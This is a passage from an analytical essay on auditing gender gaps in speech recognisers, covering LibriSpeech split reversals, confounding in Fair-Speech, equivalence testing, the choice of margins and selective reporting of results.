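| Half | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 604 | 648 |
| Other | 597 | 635 |

The cut put 50.3% of the women and 50.5% of the men in the clean half. The older recogniser must therefore have found the typical woman and the typical man about equally hard. This amounts to a small gender audit with 2,484 speakers, 34 times as many as the two test splits have. The 95% interval for the difference between those two shares is about four percentage points either way, which limits any difference between the medians to roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. (If the makers balanced the genders separately within each half, the counts say much less.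 The balance is only loose in the large training sets, one of which has 439 women and 482 men.)

### How a cut can create a reversal

Two groups with the same average difficulty can still differ in how much their members vary. Suppose that difficulty, on a log scale, has an average of 0 for both women and men, with a standard deviation of 1 for women and 1.3 for men. Now cut everybody at the centre. The average of either half of a normal distribution lies √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from the middle, so the group averages are:

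| | Women | Men | Group served worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | −0.80 | −1.04 | Women |
| Hard half | +0.80 | +1.04 | Men |
| Everybody | 0 | 0 | Neither |

To calculate gap ratios from this, we need the spread across the whole corpus. Within each LibriSpeech test split, speakers' log WER has a spread of about 0.45. WER on test-other is more than twice that on test-clean, which suggests a spread of about 0.6 over both halves combined. If women's spread is 0.6 and men's is 1.3 times as large, the gap ratio would be 0.87 in the easy half and 1.15 in the hard half. The speaker-level estimates on the real splits are 0.88 for test-clean and 1.28 for test-other.

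These figures assume that the people who were difficult for the old recogniser are also difficult for the new one. If the two recognisers' log WERs have a correlation of 0.7, the ratios move closer to 1, to 0.90 and 1.11, but still fall on opposite sides of it.

Adding more speakers wouldn't remove this reversal. Men in the easy half really would have lower WERs than women there, so the reversal would count as a crossover. But an auditor might wrongly conclude that difficult recording conditions harm men more, when the only difference is that more men than women lie at both extremes.

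A difference in averages would shift the gap in the same direction in both halves instead of reversing it. If the older recogniser had been less accurate for women, the cut would have put more women who are otherwise easy to recognise in the "other" half and kept only the easiest in the clean half. A new recogniser with no gap of its own would then appear to serve women better in both halves.

### The objection from the narrow band

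The thought experiment uses the entire hard half, but test-other comes from a band within the ranking. Speakers in a narrow band had similar WERs on the older recogniser, whatever their gender, so men's wider spread has little effect.

The effect almost disappears under either reading of "third quartile". If the band is the third quarter of all speakers, the averages in the thought experiment become 0.36 for women and 0.37 for men. If it is the third quarter of the "other" half, they become 1.01 and 1.02. In both cases, the gap ratio on test-other would be below 1.01, while test-clean, which is drawn at random from the whole easy half, would still have a ratio of about 0.87.

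This is a serious problem for the selection account, because the measured gap is larger on test-other. The account could still be right if the new recogniser's WER rises more steeply for men than for women as the older recogniser's WER rises. But that would require a real difference in how well the new recogniser works for the two groups, in addition to the selection effect.

No published study seems to have tested the selection account directly on LibriSpeech. It would be fairly easy to do so by running a recogniser that never trained on LibriSpeech on all 2,484 speakers and comparing the spread of log WER among women and men. With about 1,200 speakers in each group, a spread 1.3 times as large in one group as in the other would be unmistakable. Liu and colleagues' regression can't be used to test this because it assumes the spread across speakers is the same for both genders.

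### What the development splits add

Published results already provide a partial test, though they weren't produced for that purpose. LibriSpeech also has two development splits, dev-clean and dev-other, which come from the same two halves as the test splits but contain different speakers. *Gender domain adaptation for automatic speech recognition* (Sokolov and Savchenko, 2020) examines whether further training on one gender helps a recogniser. It also reports WER by gender on all four splits for a model trained on the full 960 hours.

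| Split | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| test-clean | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0.87 |
| dev-clean | 3.8% | 4.4% | 1.16 |
| test-other | 9.3% | 11.2% | 1.20 |
| dev-other | 9.3% | 11.2% | 1.20 |

The gap reverses between the two test splits, and also between test-clean and dev-clean. Dev-clean has 20 different women and 20 different men from the same half as test-clean. If men in the clean half were generally easier to recognise, both clean splits should have ratios below 1.

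The identical figures for test-other and dev-other might be a copying mistake. But Sokolov and Savchenko also trained one model only on men and one only on women, and these models' results do differ between the two splits. Averaging the two models' log gap ratios gives the same pattern, with 0.91 on test-clean, 1.22 on dev-clean and 1.13 on both "other" splits.

The paper gives no intervals, so those below use the speaker-level standard errors from Liu and colleagues' recogniser, which should be roughly right here too. The gap ratio is 1.00 (0.83 to 1.21) for the two clean splits together and 1.20 (0.96 to 1.51) for the two "other" splits. Clean and "other" differ by 1.2 standard errors, compared with 1.5 for this model on the test splits alone, so doubling the number of speakers weakened the evidence for a reversal. Pooling all 146 speakers gives a ratio of 1.08 (0.94 to 1.25).

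These results don't refute the selection account, because the combined clean ratio of 1.00 is only 1.5 standard errors from the 0.87 in the thought experiment. Still, the simplest explanation is that test-clean happens to contain men who are easy to recognise or women who are hard to recognise, and that men may be served slightly worse among LibriSpeech readers in general.

### Confounding

A confounder is something that affects the error rate and is more common in one group than in the other. Herron and colleagues give the example of a benchmark in which one man in 20 has Parkinson's disease but one woman in 100 does. The disease makes speech harder to recognise, so men will have a higher WER, and a careless auditor will attribute the whole difference to gender.

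For an audit, it matters whether the imbalance arose by chance. If Parkinson's were equally common among male and female volunteers, and one man with the disease happened to be placed in test-clean, he would add to the variation between speakers. A speaker-level interval already accounts for that variation, and a larger sample would reduce his effect. If the disease is more common among the men the makers recruited than among the women, the interval does not account for the difference, and recruiting more people in the same way only makes the misleading result more precise.

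Liu and colleagues simulated a systematic imbalance by varying how often a nuisance factor, which might represent a noisy room, occurred in each group. The factor raised the expected number of errors in an utterance by about 11%. The set-up otherwise matched their simulation of speaker effects, with equally large groups and no true gap.

| Utterances with the factor (first group / second group) | Average WER ratio | False positives, no adjustment | False positives, factor in the model |
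|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.000 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| 60% / 40% | 1.021 | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| 70% / 30% | 1.041 | 29.8% | 5.4% |
| 90% / 10% | 1.084 | 83.3% | 5.1% |

In the last row, an auditor would report a nonexistent gap five times out of six, even though the factor is mild and the average ratio is only 1.084. The intervals are the right width, because the simulation has no speaker effects, but the estimate is biased. More data therefore makes false findings more common. With four times as many utterances, the 12.1% in the second row would rise to about 30%.

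Adding the factor to the regression solves the problem completely, but only because the simulated data include exactly which utterances have it. LibriSpeech records only speakers' gender, so an auditor can't adjust for their other traits, though the text is available.

### Adjusting LibriSpeech for what people read

LibriVox volunteers read different books, and some books are harder to transcribe than others, so Liu and colleagues added the content of each sentence to their mixed-effects model. They used fastText, a published set of word vectors that represents each word as 300 numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. Averaging a sentence's word vectors gives 300 numbers that roughly describe its subject and style. The regression can then estimate how errors depend on these numbers and compare women and men on sentences of similar content.

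| Split | Gap ratio before adjustment | Gap ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| test-clean | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.14) | 1.01 (0.76 to 1.33) |
| test-other | 1.28 (0.93 to 1.76) | 1.19 (0.87 to 1.64) |

After adjustment, the gap on test-clean disappears and the gap on test-other shrinks by about 30% on the log scale. Both estimates are now on the same side of 1, so the reversal is gone. The difference between the two log ratios falls from 0.375 to 0.164 (about 0.8 standard errors). More than half of the disagreement between the splits may come from which books the women and men happened to read.

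Liu and colleagues conclude that acoustic characteristics seem to contribute to the gap on test-other, though they note that the gap isn't significant. The inference is weak because averaged word vectors ignore word order and probably describe rare names poorly, so some of the remaining gap could still come from the text.

The model may also adjust too much. It has 300 text variables, but test-clean has only 40 speakers, who read about two books each. Some combinations of those variables could identify a book, and therefore its reader, and so absorb differences that come from the voice. If the text variables had nearly determined the speaker's gender, the standard error of the gap would have become much larger. It rose only from 0.136 to 0.143 on test-clean and hardly changed on test-other, which is somewhat reassuring.

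Whether to adjust for text depends on what the audit is for. Herron and colleagues point out that if two groups use different words in real life, a corpus in which everyone says comparable things can't be used to measure the bias they will encounter. Someone captioning audiobooks might want the unadjusted gap, because listeners experience the errors whatever their source. But an audit of whether a recogniser handles women's and men's voices equally well should adjust for text, because a speaker's voice doesn't determine which book they read.

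### The gender gap on Fair-Speech

Fair-Speech allows a much better analysis of confounding, because its speakers reported their age, ethnicity, first language and income band as well as their gender. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced the corpus in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* and found that Whisper-large-v2 had a WER of 7.91% for men and 3.86% for women. For one of their own models, a mixed-effects regression with a speaker term gave a gap ratio of 1.39, with an interval from 1.26 to 1.53, so sampling noise is not a plausible explanation for the gender gap.

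Gender and ethnicity are confounded in these data. Veliche and colleagues note that the Black speakers' recordings include many more by men than by women, and that the reverse is true of the Asian speakers' recordings. Whisper-large-v2 had a WER of 9.52% on Black speakers and 3.7% on Asian speakers. The regression for gender adjusted for the individual speaker but not for ethnicity or age.

Herron and colleagues noticed other results that looked wrong. People aged 31 to 45 had a higher WER than every other age group, although voices change little in middle age. Native speakers of English had a slightly higher WER than average. The team therefore compared only subgroups that differed in a single respect, such as women and men of the same age band, ethnicity, income band and first language. They used three recognisers, one version of Whisper and two of wav2vec 2.0.

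The age effect disappeared under this comparison, and the gender gap was no longer significant. Women had much higher WERs than men in some subgroups and much lower WERs in others. The disadvantage of Black speakers persisted across combinations of other traits. This disadvantage also explained the odd result for native speakers, because only Black native speakers of English had clearly worse transcripts.

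The published figures don't quite support Herron and colleagues' claim that they can reasonably rule out a broad effect of gender, because ethnicity alone can't produce a gap as large as the one in Fair-Speech. Suppose every Black speaker in the corpus were a man, and no ethnic group had a gender gap of its own. Whisper-large-v2's WER, weighted by number of utterances, would then be about 7.6% for men and about 4.0% for women. The measured gap is larger, at 7.9% against 3.9%, even though the real gender imbalance among Black speakers is milder. Either age, income or some unrecorded trait contributes a good deal to the gap, or part of it is really associated with gender.

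The matched comparison also measures something slightly different, because it gives each subgroup the same weight. A subgroup with a handful of men counts as much as one with dozens. If the recogniser does badly on men mainly in one large subgroup, that will have little effect on the average over subgroups.

### The opposing reading

In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala and colleagues interpret the same corpus differently. On Common Voice, their nine recognisers had gap ratios from 0.89 to 1.00, meaning they served women slightly worse or both groups equally well. On Fair-Speech, all nine served men worse, with ratios from 1.33 to 2.42. The team thinks Fair-Speech is more trustworthy. They write that because everyone in it reads the same prompted sentences, differences in vocabulary can't hide the effect of the voice, as they do in Common Voice.

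Fair-Speech's speakers, however, made up their own commands instead of reading set sentences. Veliche and colleagues, who made the corpus, gave them broad prompts, such as asking how they would search for a song, because people pause unnaturally and stumble over unfamiliar names when they read aloud. The corpus therefore doesn't control for vocabulary in the way the argument needs.

Even if the sentences were fixed, the argument would be incomplete. Varied sentences make a measured ratio noisier, but they don't pull it towards 1. To hide a true ratio of 2, the men in Common Voice would need sentences about half as error-prone as the women's, and nothing in the comparison suggests they had them. Ginjala and colleagues also use ethnicity to explain the surprisingly high WER of Fair-Speech's native English speakers, who are disproportionately Black or Native American, but they don't apply the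 same reasoning to gender.

Confounding by ethnicity seems the better explanation for much of the gap, though the arithmetic above doesn't rule out a real effect. Common Voice can't settle the question, since its sample of volunteers may also be unbalanced in ways nobody recorded.

Fitting the mixed-effects regression to Fair-Speech would do much to show whether the voices or the imbalance is responsible for the gender gap. The model would include gender, ethnicity, age, income, first language and the text of each command, and would allow for a different gender gap in each ethnic group. If the voices are responsible, a similar ratio should remain within each large ethnic group. If the imbalance is responsible, the ratio should fall towards 1 once the model includes the other traits. The corpus has 180 Black and 124 white speakers, enough to detect a ratio of 1.4 within either group if its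 genders were roughly balanced. The genders are not balanced among the Black speakers, so the test would have less power in the group where it matters most.

New recordings would be more convincing. An auditor could ask women and men with similar backgrounds to say the same commands on the same phones, which is the experiment Ginjala and colleagues believed they had. Voice conversion software, which replaces the voice in a recording but keeps the words, would be cheaper. ElGhazaly and colleagues used it in their November 2025 paper to make opposite-gender copies of Fair-Speech recordings for training. The same copies could serve as test data, because word choice could not explain any change in WER between a recording and its copy. Flaws in the conversion might still change the WER, so the auditor would also have to convert recordings to another voice of the same gender and compare.

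### Gaps that depend on the domain

ElGhazaly and colleagues argue that group disparities arise from the model, data and task together, and are not fixed properties of the model. They therefore expect the gap to differ between corpora even after an auditor has dealt with every confounder. On this view, the question of whether a recogniser serves men worse can be answered only for specified recordings and a specified purpose.

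Their own results support the view in one respect. Basic fine-tuning on Fair-Speech cut Whisper-small's gap on held-out Fair-Speech recordings from 8.17 to 3.17 percentage points, the best result of any method they tried. But the fine-tuned model had far higher WERs for both women and men on the three other test sets. A developer who had checked only Fair-Speech would have counted the fine-tuning as progress on fairness.

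The corpora differ less when the gaps are expressed as ratios. Before fine-tuning, Whisper-small's gap ratio was 2.16 on Fair-Speech, 1.08 on test-other, 1.08 on EdAcc (video calls between friends with varied accents) and 1.05 on CognoSpeak's clinical interviews. The last three ratios are nearly the same even though the kinds of speech are very different. Fair-Speech, the exception, has a known imbalance between its women and men, whereas the CognoSpeak test set is balanced for gender and matched for age range. Much of the apparent effect of domain here could therefore come from who is in each corpus.

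Better evidence for a true interaction comes from changing one thing while keeping the speakers fixed. On Fair-Speech, Ginjala and colleagues found that speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest WER of any age group with Whisper-medium (11.8%) and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (2.8%). The people and recordings were the same, so the model must have mattered. *Speech Robust Bench* changed the sound instead, by adding adversarial noise to LibriSpeech recordings. This noise is computed specifically to make a recogniser fail, and it raised the WER of a large Whisper model significantly more for women than for men. The researchers found this puzzling, because such noise doesn't target any particular range of pitch.

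The same approach could test whether difficult recordings reverse the gender gap on LibriSpeech. An auditor could add ordinary background noise to test-clean until its overall WER matched that of test-other. If poor sound is what harms men, the gap ratio should rise from below 1 to above 1. If the ratio doesn't change, the difference between the splits has more to do with the speakers or their books. Because the test would compare the same 40 speakers with and without added noise, much of the variation between speakers would cancel out.

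A recogniser can also perform differently on two splits of one corpus because of what it was trained on. Whisper and SeamlessM4T are suspected of having already trained on some of the test recordings. Consistent with this, Attanasio and colleagues also found that both models had lower error rates on the training splits of Common Voice and VoxPopuli than on the other splits, but showed no notable difference on Fleurs.

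### Crossover and Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, the gap has the same sign under every condition but the opposite sign when the conditions are pooled. People sometimes use the name for any surprising reversal, including a crossover, in which the gap has opposite signs under two conditions. In the example below, every group has 10,000 words in total.

| | Clean speech: women / men | Difficult speech: women / men | Pooled: women / men |
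|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 5% / 4% | 10% / 12% | 7.5% / 8.0% |
| Simpson's paradox | 4% / 5% | 10% / 12% | 8.8% / 6.4% |

In the crossover row, both groups read 5,000 words of clean speech and 5,000 of difficult speech. In the Simpson's row, women read 2,000 words of clean speech and 8,000 of difficult speech, while men read 8,000 and 2,000. Men are served worse on both kinds of speech, but women have a higher overall error rate because most of the words they read are in difficult speech.

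Giving clean and difficult speech equal weight for both groups removes Simpson's paradox, and men then do worse, at 8.5% against 7% for women. No choice of weights removes a crossover, because the two conditions favour different groups. A developer whose results resemble the second row should work on men's speech generally.

As Herron and colleagues read it, the Fair-Speech result resembles Simpson's paradox but is milder, because the overall gap fades within subgroups without changing sign. LibriSpeech's reversal can't be Simpson's paradox between the two test splits, since it appears in their separate figures. Pooling the splits wouldn't create the paradox either, because test-other holds similar shares of the women (46%) and the men (44%). The paradox could still occur within a single split if women and men read books of unequal difficulty. Something like that may have happened in test-clean,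 where adjusting for the text removed the gap.

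## The difference between finding no gap and showing that there is none

A developer hoping for good news could argue from the LibriSpeech results like this:

1. If the recogniser served one gender worse, both test splits would point to that gender.
2. The splits point in opposite directions.
3. If there were a gap large enough to matter, at least one split would show it as significant.
4. Once the analysis allows for differences between speakers, neither gap is significant.
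5. So the recogniser is fair to women and men.

The splits do disagree, and neither gap is significant, but the two "if" statements are false for splits this small. With a true gap ratio of 1.2 on both kinds of recording, there is a 58% chance that neither split would show a significant gap. With no gap at all, the chance is 90%, so finding no significant gap in either split does little to distinguish the two cases.

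The speaker-level interval for the ratio of men's WER to women's on test-other runs from 0.93 to 1.76. It includes equal WERs, but also a WER for men that is 76% higher than women's. The test-clean interval includes a WER for women that is 49% higher than men's.

A non-significant gap may still be real, though it is easy to treat it as no gap. Herron and colleagues deem a recogniser fair to a group if the group's relative error is "statistically negligible". Almost any recogniser could meet that definition if the developer tested it on only four people. Liu writes that speaker terms "eliminate much of this bias" in newer audio models, and that adjusting for the text makes the remaining gaps insignificant. These adjustments changed the estimated gaps and their uncertainty but left the transcripts unchanged.

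### Equivalence testing

To show that a gap is small, an auditor has to reverse the usual test. Donald Schuirmann developed the standard method in 1987 for drug regulators, who wanted positive evidence that two versions of a medicine act alike. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applies it to insurance premiums.

The auditor first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest gap too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least that large. The auditor then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap beyond the margin against men and one to rule out such a gap against women, and claims parity only if both succeed. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives a shortcut: with each test at the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. The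 interval is 90% instead of 95% because it leaves 5% at each end, and the true gap can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

A 10% margin covers gap ratios from 1/1.10, or 0.91, to 1.10. A 25% margin covers 0.80 to 1.25. Calculating 90% intervals from the published speaker-level results gives:

| Data | Gap ratio (90% interval) | Parity within 10%? | Parity within 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|
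| test-clean | 0.88 (0.70 to 1.10) | Not shown | Not shown |
| test-other | 1.28 (0.98 to 1.67) | Not shown | Not shown |
| Both, assuming one shared gap | 1.03 (0.86 to 1.22) | Not shown | Shown |

The one successful test, for parity within 25%, depends on assuming that the two splits measure the same gap, which is questionable given that they disagree. If the true ratio typically varied by about 10% between splits, the pooled interval would widen to 0.84 to 1.28 and this test would fail too.

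Neither split had much chance of showing parity on its own. Test-other's interval is so wide that even an estimated ratio of exactly 1 would not have shown parity within 25%. Adjusting test-clean for the text gives a ratio of 1.01, which is close to equality, but the 90% interval is 0.80 to 1.28, so it doesn't rule out a gap larger than 25%.

Showing parity takes a lot of speakers, especially if a small gap exists. With a speaker spread of 0.45, an 80% chance of success and enough speech from each person to ignore counting noise, the numbers are:

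| Margin | Speakers per group, no true gap | Speakers per group, true ratio of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 70 | about 85 |
| 10% | about 380 | about 1,160 |

(Huang and Hooker's formula would give only about 275 instead of 380, because it allows for the interval crossing one end of the margin. With no true gap it can cross either end, and the chance of success with 275 speakers is about 60%.)

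### Who should set the margin

Whoever sets the margin has to do so before seeing the results. A developer who had already seen them could certify test-clean by choosing a margin of 43%, and test-other by choosing one of 68%.

Huang and Hooker's audit of 34 Illinois car insurers shows how much the result can depend on the choice of margin. They took two margins from regulatory practice, a 5% price gap from a Colorado proposal and a ratio of 0.80, which is equivalent to the 25% margin above. One insurer, Garrison, quoted 9% more in zip codes with a non-white majority than in white zip codes of comparable risk, with a 90% interval from about 8% to 11%. That interval is well within the 25% margin but entirely outside the 5% margin. Huang and Hooker required insurers to meet both, so Garrison failed. They acknowledge that margins based on the cost to consumers would be better justified.

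For speech, the harm from a gap depends on the error rate as well as the ratio. If women's WER is 1.4%, a 25% gap means one extra error for men in about 290 words. If women's WER is 12%, it means one in about 33. Attanasio and colleagues suggest deciding what WER makes a transcript unusable and comparing the share of each group's recordings that exceed it. With a limit of 20%, Whisper's transcripts of Arabic in the Fleurs corpus were unusable for half of men's recordings and 40% of women's. In Dutch, the shares were equal. An auditor could ask users what difference in those shares they would tolerate and use the answer to set a margin for WER.

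Developers are poorly placed to choose the margin, because a wide one makes their own product easier to certify. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a developer's audit of software that helps decide whether a health insurer will approve treatment. The audit uses a significance test only for screening and relies mainly on confidence intervals and a tolerance band fixed beforehand. Fixing the band stops the developer from moving it later, but the developer can still choose a generous one at the start. A regulator or a large customer would be a better choice to set the margin, provided they consult the people who depend on the transcripts.

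Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call such margins arbitrary and test for any difference from zero. This amounts to choosing a margin of zero, so with enough speakers, a recogniser with a gap ratio of 1.01 would fail.

### Who bears the uncertainty

The choice of null hypothesis determines who benefits when there is too little data. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish an optimist, who presumes that a system is fair until the data prove otherwise, from a pessimist, who presumes that it is unfair.

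The argument for the optimist is that false alarms misdirect repairs and, when repeated, give companies a reason to ignore audits. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) therefore recommend strict control of false alarms when an auditor formally certifies a violation. In large samples, their test has at most a 5% chance of declaring a violation when the true gap is within the tolerance. For early screening, where missing a problem may do more harm than an extra warning, they offer more sensitive tests that allow more false alarms near the tolerance boundary.

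Tang and colleagues assume that the auditor knows in advance which group might be worse off. On LibriSpeech, an auditor would have to run the test in both directions and use a stricter threshold for each.

The smallest samples often come from the people a system serves worst. Himmelreich and colleagues note that datasets tend to underrepresent disadvantaged groups. If an audit reports a problem only when a gap is statistically significant, it is unlikely ever to report one for a developer who records few members of such a group. Herron and colleagues acknowledge that by leaving out groups with too little data, they reinforce the discrimination that probably caused the shortage.

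To quantify the incentive, suppose the true gap ratio is 1.3, which is outside a 25% margin, and the speaker spread is again 0.45.

| Speakers per group | Ratio 1.3: no significant gap | Ratio 1.3: passes equivalence test | No gap: passes equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 2% | 1% | 94% |
| 400 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

A developer with an unfair recogniser is most likely to pass the significance rule by testing only five people, while a developer with a fair one has to test many more to pass the equivalence rule. This is a real burden on small developers, but getting the zeros in the next-to-last column means accepting the zeros in the last one.

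A gap is hardest to rule out for a group with very few recordings. Common Voice lets contributors choose "other" as their gender, and Attanasio and colleagues compared these speakers with men in five languages, in an analysis they call exploratory. The "other" group had between 8 recordings (Catalan) and 86 (Spanish). SeamlessM4T's error rate was 53% higher for this group than for men in Catalan and 39% higher in English. Whisper's error rate was 5% higher for the group in Catalan and the same as for men in English.

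Eight recordings provide very little evidence, even on generous assumptions. Suppose they come from eight different people, each reading a ten-word sentence, and that the typical WER is 10%. The recogniser would then make about eight errors in total. Even if men's WER were known exactly, a 95% interval around SeamlessM4T's ratio of 1.53 would run from about 0.7 to 3.3. The group's true error rate would have to be about three times men's to give an 80% chance of a significant result.

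It seems wrong to conclude that there is no significant gap, because the same data are consistent with a recogniser that makes three times as many errors for these speakers. Publishing the 53% as an established finding would also be wrong, and might lead the developer to work on a problem that wouldn't appear with eight other Catalan speakers.

The two sides are less opposed than they look, because refusing to certify parity is different from declaring a violation. Telling a developer that a particular group is served worse can lead to misdirected repairs. If the auditor says only that parity is unproven, the sensible response is to record more people. Requiring strong evidence for both claims leaves a large middle ground, which Huang and Hooker call "insufficient information". They put the burden of resolving these cases on the firm, because it controls the system. That is reasonable for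 a company that can afford to recruit speakers, but harder to defend for a volunteer project or for groups whose members have good reasons not to give their voices and identities to a database.

### Bernstein bounds

Standard intervals rely on approximations that can fail with few observations. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, proposes intervals from Bernstein's inequality, which holds for any sample size and doesn't require a normal distribution. Each example has a cost between 0 and a maximum $C$, such as 1 for a wrong answer, and the gap is the difference between two groups' average costs. The chance that the measured gap misses the true one by more than $t$ is at most

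$$2e^{-k}, \qquad \text{where } k = \frac{3\gamma n t^2}{6\gamma\sigma^2 + 2Ct}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the smaller group's share of the population, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the examples' contributions to the gap. Setting the expression to 5% and solving for $t$ gives the distance from the estimate to either end of a 95% interval.

Ethayarajh considers a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. With groups of equal size and the largest possible variance, an auditor would need 11,903 sentences to establish the bias, but WinoBias, then the largest dataset for the purpose, has 3,160.

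The conclusion that WinoBias is too small depends heavily on the assumed variance. With equal groups, $\sigma^2$ approaches its maximum of 4 only if the program gets nearly every sentence wrong. If the program gets a tenth of them wrong, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.4, and the same formula requires only about 1,270 sentences.

To use the bound in a speech audit, the auditor would have to count each speaker as one example, because the bound assumes independent examples, and cap WER, say at 100%, because it assumes a maximum error. Suppose that the average WER is 10% and speakers in each group have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 40 speakers, the Bernstein interval extends about 18 percentage points to either side of the gap, compared with about 3 for the usual approximation. An interval wider than the error rate itself is of little use, so the method is better suited to large audits with easily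 collected examples than to a split like test-clean.

### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

Ferrara and colleagues study yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals, and compare a group's approval rate with everyone else's. They use different methods for large and small groups. If there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group, they use an ordinary test based on the normal distribution.

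If any count is smaller, they switch to a Bayesian method. It starts by treating all combinations of the four underlying probabilities as equally plausible, then updates this distribution with the observed counts. They draw many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and calculate the difference in approval rates for each. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval, and the test finds a violation if zero lies outside it.

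Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how small a group can be before the test becomes useless. If 30% of all applicants are refused, a group of ten needs at least six refusals to count as a violation. If 90% are refused, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused. Groups below the minimum size fall in what they call the "no-power" zone, where no result could reveal discrimination.

An auditor could apply this method to speech by recording whether each speaker's WER exceeds a usable limit. The no-power calculation would be especially helpful because the auditor can do it before anyone records any speech. But the test's null hypothesis is fairness, so a group in the no-power zone can never fail the test. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, presents the method as a way to address false alarms in small groups and missed gaps in large ones,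 which leaves out missed gaps in small groups. The Bayesian draws could help with those as well. The share of draws inside a margin would give the probability of parity, and with eight people that probability would usually be too low to support a claim of parity.

### Scores that reward collecting data

A fairness score can also discourage developers from collecting data. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise a measure by Michael Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the data. If a system is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group, the weighted gap is 0.007 when that group makes up 1% of the data and 0.14 when it makes up 20%. A developer could improve the score by recording fewer people from that group.

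Their alternative uses the ends of each group's confidence interval. For a group of size $n$ with accuracy $m$, these are

$$m \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

The pessimist's score is the lowest lower end among all groups, and the optimist's is the lowest upper end. Suppose that a recogniser produces usable transcripts for 80% of the people tested in the worst-served group:

| People tested | Pessimist's score | Optimist's score |
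|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 100% (capped) |
| 86 | 73% | 87% |
| 800 | 78% | 82% |

Testing more people raises the pessimist's score and lowers the optimist's, even though the recogniser hasn't changed. Himmelreich and colleagues recognise this problem with the optimist's score, but found that the score tended to rise with more data on the benchmark datasets they tried. They retrained their models on the extra data, though, which made the models more accurate. Test speakers in a benchmark have to stay out of training, so the incentive to test fewer people would remain.

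These scores measure whether every group gets good enough service, without comparing the groups, so they are useful when two splits disagree about which group is served worse. With a speaker spread of 0.45, an auditor could be fairly confident that the recogniser Sokolov and Savchenko trained on LibriSpeech has a WER for both genders below about 14% on speech like test-other and 5.5% on speech like test-clean. The same data can't show which gender has the higher WER. These limits may be enough for somebody deciding whether the transcripts are usable, but not for somebody who objects to men getting twice as many errors as women, however low both rates are.

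### What hiring rules do with small numbers

Employment regulators have faced the small-sample problem for decades. Under the 1978 US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A rate below that threshold may not count if the difference is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. The guidelines also allow evidence from a longer period, or from similar use elsewhere, when the numbers are too small to be reliable. Ferrara and colleagues criticise the four-fifths threshold for treating a group of 10 like a group of 10,000, but that criticism applies more to researchers who borrow the fraction than to the guidelines.

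The guidelines may be withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidance on unintentional discrimination in hiring, probably these guidelines.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules let an auditor leave a category out of the main calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the exclusion and publish the number of applicants in that category and their selection or scoring rate. Publishing these numbers is a good safeguard, but a percentage is a poor test of whether a sample is too small. If there are a hundred applicants, 2% is two people, which is too few for a precise estimate, but 2% of a million applicants is 20,000 people, which is more than enough.

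Regulators wrote both sets of rules for hiring, and the four-fifths threshold in particular works badly for speech recognition because it compares success rates, and most recognisers get most words right. If women's WER is 5%, their word accuracy is 95%, and four-fifths of that is 76%. Men's WER could therefore reach 24%, nearly five times women's, before the recogniser failed the four-fifths test.

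## How an audit should report splits that disagree

The recogniser that Liu and colleagues tested in 2021 had a WER 14% lower for men than for women on test-clean, but 34% higher for men on test-other. A vendor accused of neglecting men could accurately cite only the first figure, and a critic only the second. A reader who saw just one would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish after seeing them. Reporting only one split can also be innocent, as when Garnerin and colleagues measured the gender gap only on test-clean and ElGhazaly and colleagues only on test-other. But small splits make selective reporting easy. Even if a recogniser had no gender gap, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of LibriSpeech's two test splits showed a WER at least 10% higher for men than for women, and the same chance of the reverse.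 About one time in seven, one split would show a gap that large against men and the other would show one against women.

Scoring adds more choices, such as how to clean the transcripts. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial recognisers on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They cleaned the transcripts in five ways, from leaving them nearly verbatim to removing every filler word, word fragment and repetition. Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's recogniser with minimal cleaning and significantly worse with extensive cleaning.

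An auditor with two splits, five ways of cleaning the text and two ways of averaging over speakers has twenty gender gaps to choose from. Many would be similar, but if the true gap is small, some could easily differ in sign. Mei and colleagues point out that speech companies increasingly audit their own products, and they warn that these companies may publish cherry-picked results.

### Choosing the comparison in advance

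The usual safeguard is to publish a plan before running the test. If the plan names the splits, groups and margin, the auditor can't later switch to a more convenient split, merge two age bands to hide a gap, or widen the margin to fit the result. Naming the metric, including how to clean the text, settles which of the twenty figures counts. The auditor can still run other analyses, but has to label them as unplanned.

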